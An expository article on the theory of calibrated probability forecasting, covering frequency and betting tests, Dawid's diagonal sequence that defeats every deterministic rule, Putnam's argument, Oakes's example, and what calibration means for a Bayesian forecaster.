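# Why probability forecasts cannot always be calibrated, and how continuity and randomization get around it

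## How probability forecasts are tested: frequencies and bets

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a future event, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to fault, because a 30% chance is consistent with both rain and no rain. Several hundred forecasts are easier to judge, because we can check how often it rained on the days when the forecaster said 30%. If it rained on about 30% of those days, and the other probabilities she uses match the frequencies equally well, she is calibrated. Calibration has often been treated as a minimum requirement for forecasters, and *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) cites research finding that experienced weather forecasters generally meet it.

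Theorists ask a more demanding question, which is whether any forecasting method can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. No deterministic method can, at least under the most obvious test, but two fairly modest changes to the rules make a guarantee possible. These results depend on how forecasts are tested, which theorists do either by counting frequencies or by placing bets.

### The protocol and the calibration error

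The setting is a repeated game. On each of T rounds (days, in the weather example), the forecaster looks at the record of past forecasts and outcomes and states a probability p. Then the outcome y is revealed, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and both p and y are added to the record. Theorists call whatever produces the outcomes Nature, and they leave open whether it is an indifferent process like the weather or an opponent acting strategically. A forecasting rule is a function that gives the next forecast for every possible record. Dawid's forecaster can therefore base each day's forecast on everything that has happened so far.

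A judge, however, needs to know much less than the forecaster's whole rule. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, adopted the principle that a criterion for judging forecasts should depend on the forecasts actually issued, not on what the forecaster would have said had the weather been different. Frequency tests and betting tests both satisfy this principle.

To measure how far a record is from calibration, sort the rounds into bins, a bin being a group of forecasts that the judge checks together. The simplest choice is one bin for each distinct forecast value. Let n(p) be the number of rounds with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those on which the event happened. If the forecasts are right, m(p) should be close to p × n(p). The calibration error adds up the absolute gaps:

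calibration error = sum over all p of | m(p) − p × n(p) |

Current work, such as *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026), uses this definition. Dividing by T gives the average calibration error. Here is a made-up record of ten days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast p | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
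| Rain y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster said 0.2 on five days, which implies one wet day, but two were wet, so the gap is 1. She said 0.5 on two days, which also implies one wet day, and one was wet, so the gap is 0. She said 0.8 on three days, which implies 2.4 wet days, but two were wet, so the gap is 0.4. The gaps add up to a calibration error of 1.4, and dividing by the ten days gives an average calibration error of 0.14.

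Ten days are far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Even if the chance of rain really was 0.2 on each of those five days, the number of wet days would miss its target of one about 59% of the time. Longer records reduce this noise, but slowly. If someone forecasts 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin, the gap between the number of heads and the sum of the forecasts typically grows like the square root of T, the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses it is around 50, or 0.005 per toss. Theorists therefore usually treat calibration as a long-run property, requiring the average calibration error to shrink towards zero as T grows.

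The bins in this calculation are sharp, meaning that a forecast counts wholly in or wholly out. Sharp bins can also be intervals, such as all forecasts from 0.25 up to but not including 0.5. The judge then compares the number of events in the interval with the sum of the forecasts made there. The judge also chooses how wide to make the bins, and this choice affects the error. Putting all ten days into a single bin lowers the error to 0.6, because the surplus of rain at 0.2 partly cancels the deficit at 0.8. Finer bins can raise the error. If the two forecasts of 0.5 are replaced by 0.499 on day 4 and 0.501 on day 8, a difference too small to matter in practice, each has a bin to itself and the error rises from 1.4 to about 2.4. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) gives the extreme case. On a sequence with equally many 0s and 1s, the constant forecast 0.5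 has no calibration error, but if each forecast is shifted by a different tiny amount, the error becomes proportional to T.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. Dawid mentions one who always gives the long-term relative frequency of rain. If it rains on 20% of all days, she forecasts 20% every day, and it does rain on 20% of the days with that forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a computer model that always outputs the population average is also perfectly calibrated.

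*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that calibrated forecasts can differ in usefulness, with an example in which it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)² over all rounds, captures this difference. Lower is better, and the first forecaster scores 0 while the second scores 0.25.

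The score also splits into two parts, calibration and refinement. Calibration is measured here by the average squared gap, rather than the absolute gap, between each forecast value and the frequency of the event when the forecaster used that value. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Suppose it rains on every odd day and no even day, and a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. Her refinement is perfect because days with the same forecast all have the same weather, but she is poorly calibrated because the correct forecasts were 100% and 0%.

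The ten-day record shows how the two parts can differ. Its Brier score is 0.262. Saying 0.5 every day would have scored better, at 0.25, and would have been perfectly calibrated because five of the ten days were wet. But if the forecaster's three bins are relabelled in hindsight with the frequencies that occurred in them, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.67, the score drops to 0.237. The way she sorted the days therefore carried a little information, but her poor labels raised the score by more than the sorting lowered it.

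### Choosing which days to check

A judge who suspects the 50% forecaster can check the odd days alone, when she said 50% and it rained every time. A method for choosing which days to check is called a selection rule. The idea comes from Richard von Mises, who tried to found probability theory on it in 1919. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) reports that he required the frequency of 1s in a random sequence to approach a limit, and to approach the same limit in any subsequence picked out by a permissible rule. The alternating sequence 010101… fails this requirement because the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2 in the whole sequence but is 1 in the subsequence made of every second term.

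A selection rule is permissible if it uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as the date and the full past record. It may pick the prime-numbered days or the days after a wet day, but not the wet days themselves. As Dawid points out, a judge who could see the outcome could select only dry days and force the observed frequency to zero, however good the forecasts. In forecasting, unlike in von Mises's theory, the rule may also use the forecast for the day in question, since that is public before the outcome. Sharp bins are therefore selection rules of the form "check the days on which p lies between 0.25 and 0.5". Such checks are fair to a good forecaster because Dawid's theorem implies that if the outcomes follow the stated probabilities, then on any endless selection of days made by a permissible rule, the difference between the observed frequency and the average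 forecast tends to zero with probability one.

Selection rules can reveal errors that a plain calibration check misses. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who, after r wet days out of n, announces a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for rain the next day. After 7 wet days out of 10, she says 8/12. If the overall frequency of rain settles down, her forecasts settle to the same value and she ends up calibrated, even if wet days come in clusters. But when they do, it rains on more of the days that follow a wet day than she forecasts, and checking only those days reveals the error.

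If a judge could use every possible rule for choosing which days to check, any forecaster who was less than certain would fail. For any sequence, there is in hindsight some list of dates that matches the wet days exactly, and "check these dates" is formally a rule that does not use the outcome. In the 1930s, Abraham Wald proposed fixing in advance a countable list of rules, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He proved that for any such list, many sequences pass every rule on it. The restriction matters little in practice, since only countably many rules can be described in any given language.

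### Betting against the forecaster

The other way to test a forecaster is to bet against her at her own odds. The gambler who does this is called Sceptic. In the version that Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, use, he starts with a capital of 1. Once the forecaster has announced p, he may buy tickets that cost p each and pay 1 if the event happens. If he buys M tickets, his capital changes by

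M × (y − p).

If M is negative, he sells tickets, which is a bet against the event. His only restriction is that his capital may never fall below zero, whatever the outcome. With capital K and a forecast of 0.3, he can buy at most K/0.3 tickets or sell at most K/0.7. Without this restriction the test would be worthless, because he could recover any loss by borrowing money and betting more.

If p is the true chance of the event, each bet has an expected gain of zero, and a gambler who plays only such bets seldom gets rich. Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 book, limits how often this can happen. When the forecasts are right, the probability that Sceptic ever multiplies his starting capital by 20 is at most 1 in 20. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) stresses that this holds no matter how long the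 game goes on. His capital at any point therefore measures the evidence so far against the forecaster. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) describes someone who turns one dollar into $1,000 over a year or two by betting against a weather forecaster, which makes it hard to go on trusting the forecasts.

If a forecaster says 0.3 every day for an event that happens half the time, Sceptic can profit by buying as many tickets as he has units of capital, so M = K. When the event happens, he gains 0.7 per ticket, which multiplies his capital by 1.7. When it doesn't, he loses 0.3 per ticket, which multiplies his capital by 0.7. One day of each kind, in either order, multiplies it by 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19. After 20 days, ten of each kind, he has 5.7 times his starting capital, and after 100 days, fifty of each, he has about 6,000 times. In the frequency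 test on the same 100 days, the event happens 50 times where the forecasts implied 30, an average calibration error of 0.2, so the forecasts do badly on both tests.

Sceptic can lose money by betting too much, even when the odds favour him. If he had bought twice as many tickets, the factors would have been 2.4 and 0.4. Their product is 0.96, so after 100 days he would have had only 0.13 of his starting money. If the forecaster had been right, with the event happening on 30 days in 100, the original strategy would have left him with roughly a ten-thousandth of his money.

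In practice Sceptic does not know beforehand whether 0.3 is too low or too high, so he can put half his money into an account that buys and half into one that sells. The selling account loses nearly everything, the buying account grows at the same rate as before, and after 100 days he holds 3,000 where he might have held 6,000. Not knowing the direction delays his gains by about eight days.

Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, turn this device into a theorem. Let an account buy ε × K tickets each round, with ε a small fixed number such as 0.01. After T rounds it has multiplied its money by the product of all the factors 1 + ε(y − p). Suppose the account never grows beyond some bound C. Take logarithms and use the fact that ln(1 + u) is at least u − u² whenever u is at least −1/2. The result is

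average of (y − p) ≤ ε + ln C / (ε × T).

The last term tends to zero as T grows, so in the long run the average of y − p is at most ε unless the account grows without bound. Sceptic opens accounts for ever smaller values of ε, betting in both directions, so either the average of y − p tends to zero or he becomes infinitely rich. To test calibration bin by bin, he opens a separate family of accounts for each bin and uses them to bet only on rounds when the forecast falls in that bin. He tests a selection rule in the same way, with its own accounts.

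Splitting money between accounts is useful beyond this proof because it combines many tests into one. If one strategy would give Sceptic capital K₁ and another K₂, then dividing his starting money between them in proportions a and 1 − a gives him a × K₁ + (1 − a) × K₂. This is never negative, and it grows without limit if either part does. Vovk and Shafer point out that the argument extends to any countable collection of strategies, for instance by putting 1/2 of the money in the first account, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. A forecaster then only has to hold down the capital of the combined strategy to pass all the tests. However, the combined strategy can take longer to reveal a discrepancy. The tenth account starts with only 1/1,024 of the money. In the example above, capital doubles roughly every eight days, so a discrepancy that only the tenth account can exploit would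 take about eighty extra days to show. Vovk and Shafer concede that averaging too many strategies "loses contact with practicality".

Applied work has started to use tests of this type. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses them to monitor inflation forecasts in simulated real time. For forecasts one step ahead, the evidence multiplies from one forecast to the next, exactly as Sceptic's capital does. At longer horizons, successive forecasts overlap, so the evidence has to be combined differently.

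### What bets catch that frequencies miss

Every frequency check can be turned into a bet, but Ville showed that the two kinds of test are not equivalent. Take a forecast of 0.5 every day, as for a fair coin, and any countable list of selection rules. There is a sequence in which the frequency of 1s tends to one half under every rule that selects infinitely many days, yet the 1s never outnumber the 0s at any point. The sequence passes all these frequency checks even though it does not look like tosses of a fair coin.

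Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2018), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, give a short proof, and when the list is finite their construction is easy to run by hand. On each day, note which rules on the list select that day. If exactly this combination of rules has come up an even number of times before, write 0, and otherwise write 1. With the two rules "check every day" and "check the day after each 1" the recipe yields

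0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 …

In the long run, half of all outcomes are 1s, and so are half of the outcomes that follow a 1. But the 1s never outnumber the 0s, so whenever the two counts are level, the next outcome has to be 0. Sceptic bets everything on 0 at those times, which are days 1, 3, 7, 11 and every fourth day after that, and doubles his money each time. By day 43 he has 4,096 times what he started with.

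A selection rule that picks the days when the counts are level would also expose this sequence, but Ville's theorem still holds when that rule is added to the list. If we also add, for every d, a rule that picks the days on which the 0s lead by exactly d, another sequence passes, in which the lead of the 0s tends to infinity so slowly that the limiting frequencies do not change. Sceptic can beat that sequence by staking one unit on 0 every day, because his capital always equals 1 plus the lead and so grows without limit. Bienvenu and Shen split the money between strategies of both sorts to get a single strategy that beats every sequence in which the 1s never lead.

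Such sequences violate the law of the iterated logarithm. For a fair coin, this law says that the number of heads in n tosses deviates from n/2 by nearly √(n ln ln n / 2) infinitely often in both directions. At a million tosses, that is about 1,150. A deviation this small barely changes the frequency of heads, so frequencies can't reveal a violation of the law, but a betting strategy can. Ville proved more generally that an event has probability zero exactly when some strategy's capital grows to infinity if the event occurs. So for every law that holds with probability one, some betting strategy can detect a violation.

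William Feller, who reviewed one of Ville's early papers, saw no reason for the change, according to Bienvenu and Shen. One could also defend von Mises by saying that he only wanted enough to make sense of frequencies. Vovk and Shafer side with Ville, and they think that much of the literature on calibrated forecasting stays too close to von Mises. The difference may not matter much to someone who cares only about frequencies, but betting is a better standard, though harder to meet, for someone who wants forecasts that no statistical test can discredit.

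### "For every sequence"

Most guarantees in statistics hold with high probability, provided the data follow an assumed probability model. The guarantees at issue in calibration theory assume no model of the weather. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days, and the forecaster must do well on each of them, however implausible. Shafer and Vovk's theorem about Sceptic is of this type, since it holds on every sequence. The forecaster would like a matching result, a method that keeps Sceptic poor on every sequence. If she draws her forecasts at random, her expected error must be small for each sequence, where the expectation is over her draws alone and the weather still has no probabilities.

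Describing Nature as an opponent doesn't require believing that it is malicious. Shafer and Vovk remark that Nature may be nothing more than the outcomes that actually occur, with no strategy behind them. A guarantee that holds against a strategic opponent also holds for outcomes with no strategy behind them, such as the weather.

How much such an opponent knows matters when the forecasting rule is randomized. Ji and Gu distinguish an oblivious Nature, which fixes the entire sequence of outcomes before the first forecast, from an adaptive one, which picks each outcome based on the earlier forecasts and outcomes. The distinction makes no difference against a deterministic rule. Such a rule gives one definite forecast for each record, so anyone who knows the rule can simulate the whole game and write down in advance the outcomes an adaptive Nature would choose. A randomized rule draws each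 forecast from a probability distribution, so the simulation no longer reproduces the real game. An oblivious Nature that knows the rule can work out the forecaster's average prediction at each step, as Ji and Gu do in one of their constructions, but not the numbers she will draw. An adaptive Nature sees each drawn number, but only after choosing that day's outcome.

Papers also differ in whether Nature sees the current forecast p before choosing the outcome y. In Ji and Gu, as in Dai and Fishelson, both sides move simultaneously, so Nature doesn't see p. In Vovk and Shafer's basic game, Nature moves second and does see it. The order makes no difference for a deterministic rule, because Nature could have computed p anyway. It matters for a randomized rule, because the random draw hides p only if Nature must choose y before seeing it.

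## Why every deterministic forecasting rule fails on some sequence

Anyone who knows a deterministic rule can calculate each day's forecast before that day's weather arrives, and can therefore construct a sequence of outcomes on which the rule is badly miscalibrated. In this sequence, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry whenever it is 50% or more. Dawid published this construction in 1985, and the resulting sequence, which depends on the rule, is known as Dawid's sequence.

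### The proof

Two sharp bins are enough to show the failure: a low bin for forecasts below 0.5 and a high bin for forecasts of 0.5 or more. Suppose that after *T* days the low bin holds *a* forecasts and the high bin holds *b*, so *a* + *b* = *T*.

In the low bin the event happened every time, a times in all. The forecasts there were all below 0.5, so together they implied at most a/2 events, and the gap is at least a/2. In the high bin the event never happened, although the forecasts implied at least b/2 events, so the gap there is at least b/2. Adding the two gives

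calibration error ≥ a/2 + b/2 = T/2.

The average calibration error is therefore at least 0.5, however long the record. After 10,000 days the total error is at least 5,000, compared with about 50 in the coin-tossing example. The proof does not depend on how the rule produces its forecasts, so the same bound applies to a table of past frequencies and a detailed simulation of the atmosphere.

Finer bins don't help the forecaster. If each distinct forecast value has its own bin, every bin lies wholly on one side of 0.5, so the misses in it all have the same sign and cannot cancel. The calibration error then equals the sum of |y − p| over all days, which is the largest value any choice of bins could give for the same record. No lower bound higher than T/2 holds for every rule, because a forecaster who says 0.5 every day gets only dry days and has an error of exactly T/2.

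In *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, V'yugin (2008) calls a forecaster calibrated in the long run if the average of y − p tends to zero in every interval that contains infinitely many of her forecasts. On Dawid's sequence, at least one of the two bins contains infinitely many forecasts, and the average there always stays at least 0.5 away from zero. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, calls the requirement for just these two bins high-low calibration and remarks that almost any interesting notion of calibration implies it. Deterministic rules still fail under the looser requirement in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), which allows an average error up to some small constant, such as 0.1 or 0.01.

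With a single bin for all forecasts, however, a deterministic rule can succeed on every sequence. *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (Vovk, 2006) gives a simple example. The rule forecasts 0.5 on the first day, then 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry one. When we add up y − p, each outcome cancels against the next day's forecast, leaving only the last outcome minus 0.5. The total number of events is therefore never more than half an event away from the total that the forecasts implied. Yet on the Dawid sequence constructed against it, this rule is completely wrong every day after the first, and its error with two bins is T − 0.5. One bin is therefore too easy a test, although no deterministic rule can pass the test with two bins on every sequence.

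### Laplace's rule

A forecaster using Laplace's rule gives rain a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k wet days out of n. Her first ten days against Dawid's sequence look like this.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast p | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/11 |
| Rain y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

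On odd-numbered days, the forecaster has seen as many wet days as dry ones, so she gives rain a probability of exactly 1/2, and it stays dry. On even-numbered days, she has seen one more dry day than wet, so she gives a probability slightly below 1/2, and it rains. This pattern repeats forever, so it never rains after a forecast of exactly 1/2 and always rains after a forecast just below 1/2.

After ten days, the high bin contains five forecasts of 1/2 and no wet days, a gap of 2.5. The low bin contains five wet days, but its forecasts add up to about 2.06, a gap of 2.94. The two gaps give a calibration error of 5.44, slightly above the guaranteed minimum of 5. After 1,000 days, the error is about 501.5.

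But a judge who puts every forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 into one wide bin sees almost nothing wrong. It rained on five of the first ten days, and the forecasts implied 4.56 rainy days. After 1,000 days the gap is only about 1.5 rainy days, because the surplus of rain on even days cancels the deficit on odd days. Rounding also hides the problem. If she rounds her forecasts to whole percentages, they are all 50% from day 99 on, and it rains on half of those days. Her unrounded forecast on day 1,000 is 500/1001, which is 0.0005 below 1/2.

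A difference of 0.0005 would hardly matter to someone planning a picnic, so a user of the forecasts could hardly act on the error that the sharp boundary at 0.5 adds. The forecaster has also missed an important pattern, the alternating weather, but a judge can find it by checking the odd days alone, without that boundary. Cruder rules fail much more visibly. A forecaster who always says 90% gets no rain at all, and the error appears with bins of any width.

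### Doubling Sceptic's money

Sceptic can double his capital every day on Dawid's sequence, using a strategy from Vovk and Shafer that depends only on his capital K and the forecast p. If p is below 0.5, he buys K/(1 − p) tickets. It then rains, and he gains 1 − p on each ticket, which is K in total. If p is 0.5 or more, he sells K/p tickets. It then stays dry, and he gains p on each ticket, which is again K in total.

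The gambler starts with 1 and bets against Laplace's rule. On day 1 he sells two tickets at 1/2 each, it stays dry, and he has 2. On day 2 the price is 1/3, so he buys three tickets for a total of 1. It rains, the tickets pay 3, and he has 4. By day 10 he has 1,024. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, his chance of ever reaching 1,024 would be at most 1 in 1,024, by Ville's inequality.

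He also obeys the rule against going into debt. If he buys and it stays dry, he loses K × p/(1 − p), which is less than K because p is below 0.5. If he sells and it rains, he loses K × (1 − p)/p, which is at most K. At a forecast of exactly 0.5, he would lose all his money on a wrong bet, so this strategy would be unwise against ordinary weather.

Sceptic succeeds only if Nature cooperates. Vovk and Shafer also show that Nature can prevent him from ever making money, whatever he does, by keeping the day dry when he buys and making it rain otherwise. Sceptic therefore has no strategy that beats every deterministic forecaster regardless of the weather. The doubling argument shows only that no deterministic forecaster is safe from every combination of bets and weather.

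### Nature need not watch

The weather doesn't have to react to the forecasts for the rule to fail. Someone who knows the rule can simulate the game before any real forecasts are made, writing 1 whenever the simulated forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For Laplace's rule, this gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

Keeping the rule secret would not help, because a sequence on which it fails exists whether or not anybody calculates it, and the weather could follow that sequence by accident. Basing the forecasts on extra information, such as barometer readings, would not help either. For any fixed list of readings, each forecast again depends only on the past weather, so the same procedure produces a sequence on which the rule fails.

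If a computer program can run the rule, a slightly longer program can print the Dawid sequence for that rule. As Vovk observes, someone else could then predict the sequence perfectly, even though the original rule is always on the wrong side of 0.5. Laplace's forecaster, for example, would do much better if she noticed that her sequence alternates. But changing her method creates a new rule, which has its own bad sequence. Suppose she forecasts the opposite of yesterday's weather every day, starting with 0. In the new sequence it rains on the first day, so she forecasts 0 for the second day and it rains again, and this repeats forever.

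### Putnam's diagonal argument

The trick predates the literature on calibration. Vovk and Shafer trace it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Carnap hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a number measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, such as that the next observation will be of a certain kind. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam set out to show that no such definition could be adequate.

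He made two demands of any such definition, which *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2017) states in a simplified form. First, if the observations follow a pattern that a program can generate, the probability the method gives to the correct next outcome must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there. Second, a program must be able to compute the method's probabilities. No method of Carnap's type can meet both demands. If a method meets the second, a program can
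 compute the probability that the next observation has some property, then generate an observation that lacks the property if that probability is above 0.5 and has it otherwise. When the program does this at every step, the method never gives the actual outcome a probability above 0.5, so it fails the first demand.

Putnam's construction differs from Dawid's only when the forecast is exactly 0.5, in which case Putnam lets the event happen and Dawid doesn't. Applied to Laplace's rule, Putnam's version gives 1, 0, 1, 0, … instead of 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Logicians call such arguments diagonal, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, Cantor builds a sequence that differs from the first listed sequence in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on.

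Carnap could reply that some patterns are too artificial to matter. When Putnam gave the example of a law under which the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, Carnap answered that no physicist would take it seriously. He would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those immediately before it. This may be a reasonable reply to the prime-number law, but Laplace's rule fails even on the alternating sequence. That sequence is about as simple a law as Carnap's restriction allows, since each outcome depends only on the one before.

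Putnam thought that science escapes the diagonal argument by proposing theories and using the first one proposed that agrees with all the data so far. If the true theory is ever proposed, this method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg objects that the method's success depends on which theories people propose. Once someone specifies how the theories arise, the result is one particular method, and the diagonal argument applies to it as well.

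One could instead give up the second demand. A predictor developed by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin recognizes every pattern that a program can generate, but no program can compute its predictions exactly. It avoids the contradiction because no program can print its bad sequence either. But it still can't be calibrated on every sequence, because Dawid's argument requires only that the bad sequence exist, whether or not a program can print it.

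### How often the weather must go against the forecaster

Dawid's sequence contradicts the forecaster every single day, but a rule can fail with much less opposition. Suppose the weather follows Dawid's recipe except on F of the T days. Each ordinary day adds at least 0.5 to the error in the two bins, and each exceptional day takes away at most 0.5. The total is therefore at least

(T − F)/2 − F/2 = T/2 − F.

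If the weather departs from the recipe on 10% of days, the average calibration error is still at least 0.4. Over 1,000 days, more than 10¹³⁹ sequences depart from it on at most 100 days, and the rule fails badly on all of them. But they are a tiny minority of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible sequences. If a fair coin decided each day's weather, the chance of getting one of them would be below 1 in 10¹⁶¹.

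On an endless sequence, the weather could be anything on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and follow the recipe on all other days. The free days are too rare to affect the long-run average, and the different ways of filling them give uncountably many bad sequences. Belot reports a stronger result that Mark Schervish proved in 1985. There are uncountably many sequences on each of which every forecasting rule that a program can compute fails, even with only the two bins.

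Nature can also merely change the odds. In 1982 Dawid had proved that a forecaster whose forecasts all come from one probability distribution over possible sequences is certain, by her own lights, that she will be calibrated. He thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some forecaster of this type would really be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, took a single page to show that none is. He lets the forecast p determine the true chance of rain through the function

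f(p) = p + 1/2 if p is at most 1/2, and f(p) = 1 − p if p is above 1/2.

The chance of rain is 0.7 after a forecast of 0.2, 1 after 0.5, and 0.1 after 0.9. It never equals the forecast, because adding 1/2 always changes p, and 1 − p equals p only at p = 1/2, where the first formula applies. If the forecaster says 0.2 on infinitely many days, rain on those days behaves like tosses of a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, so its frequency tends to 0.7 with probability one. Likewise, for any other forecast she repeats infinitely often, the frequency of rain tends to the value the function assigns to that forecast.

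Oakes's construction is less damaging than Dawid's because the chance of rain stays close to the forecast when the forecast is just above 1/2. After a forecast of 0.51, for example, the chance of rain is 0.49. A forecaster could therefore forecast 0.6, 0.55, 0.533 and so on, decreasing towards 0.5 without ever repeating a value. The true chances would also approach 0.5, so the difference between her average forecast and the frequency of rain would tend to zero in any bin she uses infinitely often. She would still be miscalibrated under Dawid's construction, where it would never rain because all her forecasts are at least 0.5.

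### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the day's forecast to be available, or at least computable, before the outcome is settled. Randomization is the standard way to drop this assumption. If Nature can't see the forecaster's random draw in time, it can't follow Dawid's recipe, which depends on the exact forecast.

The test must also have a sharp boundary, although it need not be at 0.5. For a boundary at c, let the event happen exactly when the forecast is below c. Each day then adds at least 1 − c to the error in the low bin or at least c to the error in the high bin, so the average error is at least the smaller of c and 1 − c. With a boundary at 0.3, it is at least 0.3. Sceptic's doubling strategy also has a jump. With a capital of 1, he buys almost two tickets at a forecast of 0.499 and sells two at 0.5. Oakes's function must jump too, because a continuous function from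 [0, 1] to itself always equals p at some point p. Continuous tests drop the assumption of a sharp boundary. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, point out that such tests cannot sharply separate forecasts just below 0.5 from those at or just above it, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision.

The argument also assumes that every sequence of outcomes is possible. A forecaster who is sure that the weather follows a particular probability distribution can drop this assumption. Dawid's theorem then implies that she should expect to be calibrated, but she can be no more confident of this than she is of the distribution.

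A less obvious assumption is that the forecaster must announce a single number. Gupta and Ramdas let her announce two neighbouring values on a grid, such as 0.45 and 0.55, and count the higher one if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't. Suppose it has rained too often on the days counted under 0.45 and too seldom on those counted under 0.55. If she announces both, a dry day counts under 0.45 and a wet day under 0.55, so either outcome moves one of the two frequencies in the right direction. With this allowance, a deterministic rule can reduce the average calibration error to a small fixed tolerance on every sequence, even if Nature sees both numbers before choosing the outcome.

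## What the impossibility means for a Bayesian

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, and makes each forecast by conditioning the prior on what she has seen. Suppose she thinks two climates are equally likely, one with a 20% chance of rain every day and one with a 70% chance. Her first forecast is 45%. If it rains, the probability of the wetter climate rises to 7/9, and her second forecast is about 59%. Laplace's rule also comes from a prior, in which every day has the same unknown chance of rain and all values of that chance are equally likely.

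Every deterministic rule based on the record corresponds to some prior, because multiplying successive forecasts gives a probability for every possible record. If a rule says 0.3 on day 1 and 0.5 after a wet first day, it implies a probability of 0.15 for two wet days. A Bayesian who forecasts from the record is following such a rule, so there are sequences on which she is badly miscalibrated, even though by Dawid's 1982 theorem she must be certain she will be calibrated.

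### Dawid's theorem

The theorem assumes that the forecaster is coherent, meaning that no combination of bets she considers fair is certain to lose money. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance is incoherent, because she would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together always pay 1. A coherent forecaster's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

By the theorem, a Bayesian forecaster's own prior assigns probability one to her being calibrated on any infinite selection of days made by a permissible rule. The rule may use barometer readings that never enter the record, provided she knew them when she made the forecast. She can also choose a different event each day. If every evening she names a range that she is 75% sure will contain the next day's maximum temperature, she must expect 75% of her ranges to be right in the long run.

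The proof is a law of large numbers for the forecast errors y − p. The expected value of each error is zero, given everything she knows beforehand. In her view, errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, even if the weather is strongly correlated from day to day. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n selected errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average differs from zero by d or more is at most its variance divided by d². After 10,000 selected days, she must therefore assign a probability of at most 1% to an average error of 0.05 or more in either direction.

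This bounds the error after a fixed number of selected days. To show that the average settles at zero for good, Dawid divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and adds up the results. The variance of this running total never exceeds

(1/4) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24,

or about 0.41. By the martingale convergence theorem, a total that has bounded variance and whose every new term has expected value zero converges with probability one. It then follows from a result known as Kronecker's lemma that the ordinary average of the errors tends to zero.

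All the probabilities in this proof come from the forecaster's own prior. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, distinguishes the distribution behind the forecasts from the one that governs the outcomes, and points out that coherence does not make them the same. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane gave the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. She is coherent, but Kadane expected her forecasts to fail within days.

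### The recalibration puzzle

Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on 1,000 days and it rained on 200 of them. Other people might sensibly read her next 30% as 20%. But if she makes the same correction herself, she becomes incoherent. Her 30% for tomorrow already takes the whole record into account, so she would be giving one event two probabilities on the same information. A gambler could sell her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains for 0.30 and buy it back for 0.20, and she would lose 0.10 whether or not it rains.

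The puzzle doesn't arise for someone who answers 1,000 quiz questions before seeing any solutions. If she then learns that only 20% of the statements she rated at 30% were true, she can coherently lower her probability for the next such statement, because she chose 30% without knowing her results.

In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster states her median for the next day's maximum temperature every evening. Whatever has happened so far, she gives a probability of 1/2 to the maximum exceeding that median, so under her prior the results behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the temperature exceeds her median on 80 days out of 100. Under her prior, the probability of 80 or more such days is about 1 in 1.8 billion. She may learn about the weather from this and name higher medians, but she can never think that the median she has just named is too low.

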